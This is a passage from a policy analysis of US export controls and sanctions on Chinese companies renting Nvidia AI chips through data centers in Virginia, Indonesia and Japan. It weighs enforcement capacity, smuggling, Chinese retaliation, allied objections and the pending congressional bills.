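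The two agencies also need different things from the companies they regulate. Banks and large technology companies already screen customers against OFAC's lists every day, so a new listing takes effect without an inspector. Fear of penalties can be enough to make companies comply even when OFAC brings few cases. It brought 17 penalty cases in 2023, totaling $1.5 billion, and 12 in 2024, totaling $49 million.

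BIS has to know what is happening inside data centers on other continents. Congress raised the bureau's budget from $191 million to $235 million for 2026, which helps an agency that the Government Accountability Office had found overstretched. But the Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer could perhaps visit the operator in Batam once a year. The visit would confirm that the chips were there, which nobody disputes, but not necessarily who was using them.

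Technology can help with only part of this. Nvidia has software that estimates where a Blackwell chip is, but Tang and Tran describe early versions of such tools as accurate to a few hundred miles. That is too imprecise to distinguish Singapore from Batam, which is about 20 kilometers (12 miles) away. Even an exact location would not reveal the tenant. The memo therefore asks whether the intelligence agencies are now better placed than BIS to establish who is breaking the rules.

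The same BIS staff also have to pursue smuggling, which may be as large a problem as rentals. Nanos and colleagues estimate that China has obtained restricted Nvidia chips that together use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At one to two kilowatts per chip, that is very roughly a million chips. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Some of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues respond that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that fits AI servers and little else. This is good evidence that the trade is large, but weaker evidence of its exact size.

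If Chinese companies lose their rentals, some will probably buy smuggled chips instead, as Tang and Tran expected. This will probably be expensive. Downing reported that a B300 rack cost $2.8 million on the black market even before the rule.

### The case for cutting off the rentals

Tan argues for restricting the cloud because banning chip sales while allowing rentals is inconsistent, and because rented chips have military uses. Autonomous weapons and some battlefield decisions need local chips, but rented chips are good enough to train leading models and analyze intelligence. The Pentagon uses the same kinds of chips in its work on automated targeting.

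Supporters also make a commercial argument. American developers have spent billions of dollars on their models, and a Chinese competitor that rents American chips might match them sooner and more cheaply, then take customers around the world. Nvidia argues instead that access to its chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

H200 sales give Nvidia's argument little support. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Beijing reportedly made some purchases of foreign chips conditional on buying Chinese ones too. But Chinese companies signed contracts to rent Blackwell chips for years ahead. Nvidia could fairly say that rentals, unlike sales, had created dependence, and that the November rule gives up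 that dependence.

A single rental may also be too small to matter. The start-up in Batam has even fewer chips than INF Tech has in Jakarta, so there is good reason not to worry much about it, but its small size doesn't justify leaving the whole rental market alone.

The think tank American Action Forum concludes more broadly that export controls can slow China but not stop it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which delayed the bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. More recently, DeepSeek has built highly capable models with limited computing power. Many supporters of controls would accept that conclusion because they want time, and AI is advancing so quickly that a year's delay could matter a great deal.

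### Chinese retaliation

The clearest precedent is China's response to BIS's affiliates rule in autumn 2025. Ten days after BIS issued the rule, China announced controls on rare earths that would have required a license even for some foreign-made products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Tan notes that American tariffs also contributed to the response, and that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs.

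The affiliates rule drew retaliation even though it was an export control, so Washington cannot avoid retaliation just by choosing export controls over Treasury sanctions. The number of companies affected probably matters more than the instrument, and the affiliates rule hit thousands at once. Blocking Tencent or banning all AI computing services to China would anger Beijing more than blocking one start-up, which would be a minor irritation. Section 744.24 doesn't name any companies, but it hurts the largest ones most.

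China can also punish companies that comply with US restrictions. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to carry out foreign countries' "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organizations, and lets the injured party sue in a Chinese court. If the American provider in Virginia closed the start-up's account, the start-up could claim damages in Shanghai. The law applies whether the United States calls its measure a sanction or an export control. The threat is serious for a company with staff and customers in China, but an Indonesian operator with neither faces little risk.

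The risk of retaliation is a reason to prepare, for instance by stockpiling magnets, and perhaps to act in steps. If Washington treated that risk as decisive, Beijing could block any effective American control by threatening to retaliate.

### Allies and Chinese hardware

American Action Forum warns that US controls have usually been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, which lets foreign companies take business that American ones must refuse. For rentals, this objection is stronger against a ban on American cloud services than against a control on the chips themselves. If the Treasury banned only American cloud services, the start-up could move from Virginia to Batam the next week and rent the same Nvidia chips from an Indonesian operator. Under a chip control, that operator would have hardly any non-Chinese supplier to turn to.

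China will not always be short of AI chips to export. Tan reports forecasts that Southeast Asia's market for space in shared data centers will grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. If the region's operators fill the new data centers with Chinese hardware, Washington will have less influence over the region's technical standards and no chip licenses to attach conditions to. The five-country requirement makes this more likely than a rule aimed only at Chinese tenants would, because it also delays operators that have no Chinese tenants.

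Allied governments object to American law applying in their territory even when they share its aim. Roll Call reports that the Dutch government has opposed a bill on chipmaking equipment because it would affect ASML, the Dutch equipment maker. The bill would impose American controls on allied companies if their own governments did not act. Japan and Indonesia could make a similar complaint about section 744.24. Secondary sanctions would offend them more, because the United States would be threatening the bank accounts of companies that had broken no local law.

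### What American intelligence would lose

Tan argues that Chinese companies' use of American clouds may help US intelligence agencies follow their progress. This argument applies best to the Virginia rental, where an American company holds the start-up's data. The providers in Batam and Tokyo are foreign, so the agencies would need other methods there.

The argument therefore supports leaving the Virginia route open for a time, as the November rule does, intentionally or not. How much the agencies learn this way is secret. Any benefit is probably limited, because a company with something to hide would be the least likely to rent in Virginia.

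### Using the threat too early

Before the November rule, Tan wrote that the administration could use cloud controls "only once", because acting while the danger was modest would leave it with less to threaten Beijing with later. Tang and Tran make the related point that tighter conditions encourage China to build its own chips, which shortens the period in which American controls have any effect.

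Tan also gives the opposing argument, that closing the rental route makes the remaining licenses more valuable, because Washington gains little from offering or withholding licenses for older chips while Chinese companies can rent newer ones. Either way, the administration has kept some leverage, because BIS decides applications under section 744.24 case by case. But the threat no longer surprises Chinese companies, which have begun to plan for a future without rented Nvidia chips, and a generous licensing policy may not persuade them to stop.

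Some legislators oppose any use of the controls as leverage in negotiations. If the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, trading access to them for magnets does not make them less dangerous. At a news conference in September 2026, Senator Chuck Schumer accused President Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls."

### Who prefers which instrument

Most detailed proposals for cloud computing favor export controls, though for different reasons. The specialists whom Tang and Tran consulted liked conditions on exported chips because the government can require approved locations, screened users and auditable records. Some discussed a "tiered cloud," with strict checks for Blackwell-class chips and much lighter ones for older hardware. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also prefers export controls, provided Congress writes limits into the statute.

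Roll Call reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants Congress to set AI export policy by law, so that the president cannot settle it in talks with Beijing and technology executives. The Remote Access Security Act would not achieve this, because it would only authorize BIS to act. The AI Overwatch Act comes closer, since it would itself forbid Blackwell-class sales to China for a fixed period.

Industry groups have opposed several of the chip bills. In September a coalition led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep a chip-tracking bill out of the defense bill, arguing that it would make foreign customers distrust American products. This argument applies more strongly to rentals, because a customer that depends on a remote service can lose it overnight.

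The United States and the European Union both used sanctions to restrict computing services to Russia. Sanctions suit a country with which Western companies already did little business. For China, the BIS announcement of the November rule shows that the Treasury itself chose an export control. That choice makes sense for the Batam rental, but for the Virginia rental, sanctions were the better instrument, and the Treasury didn't use them.
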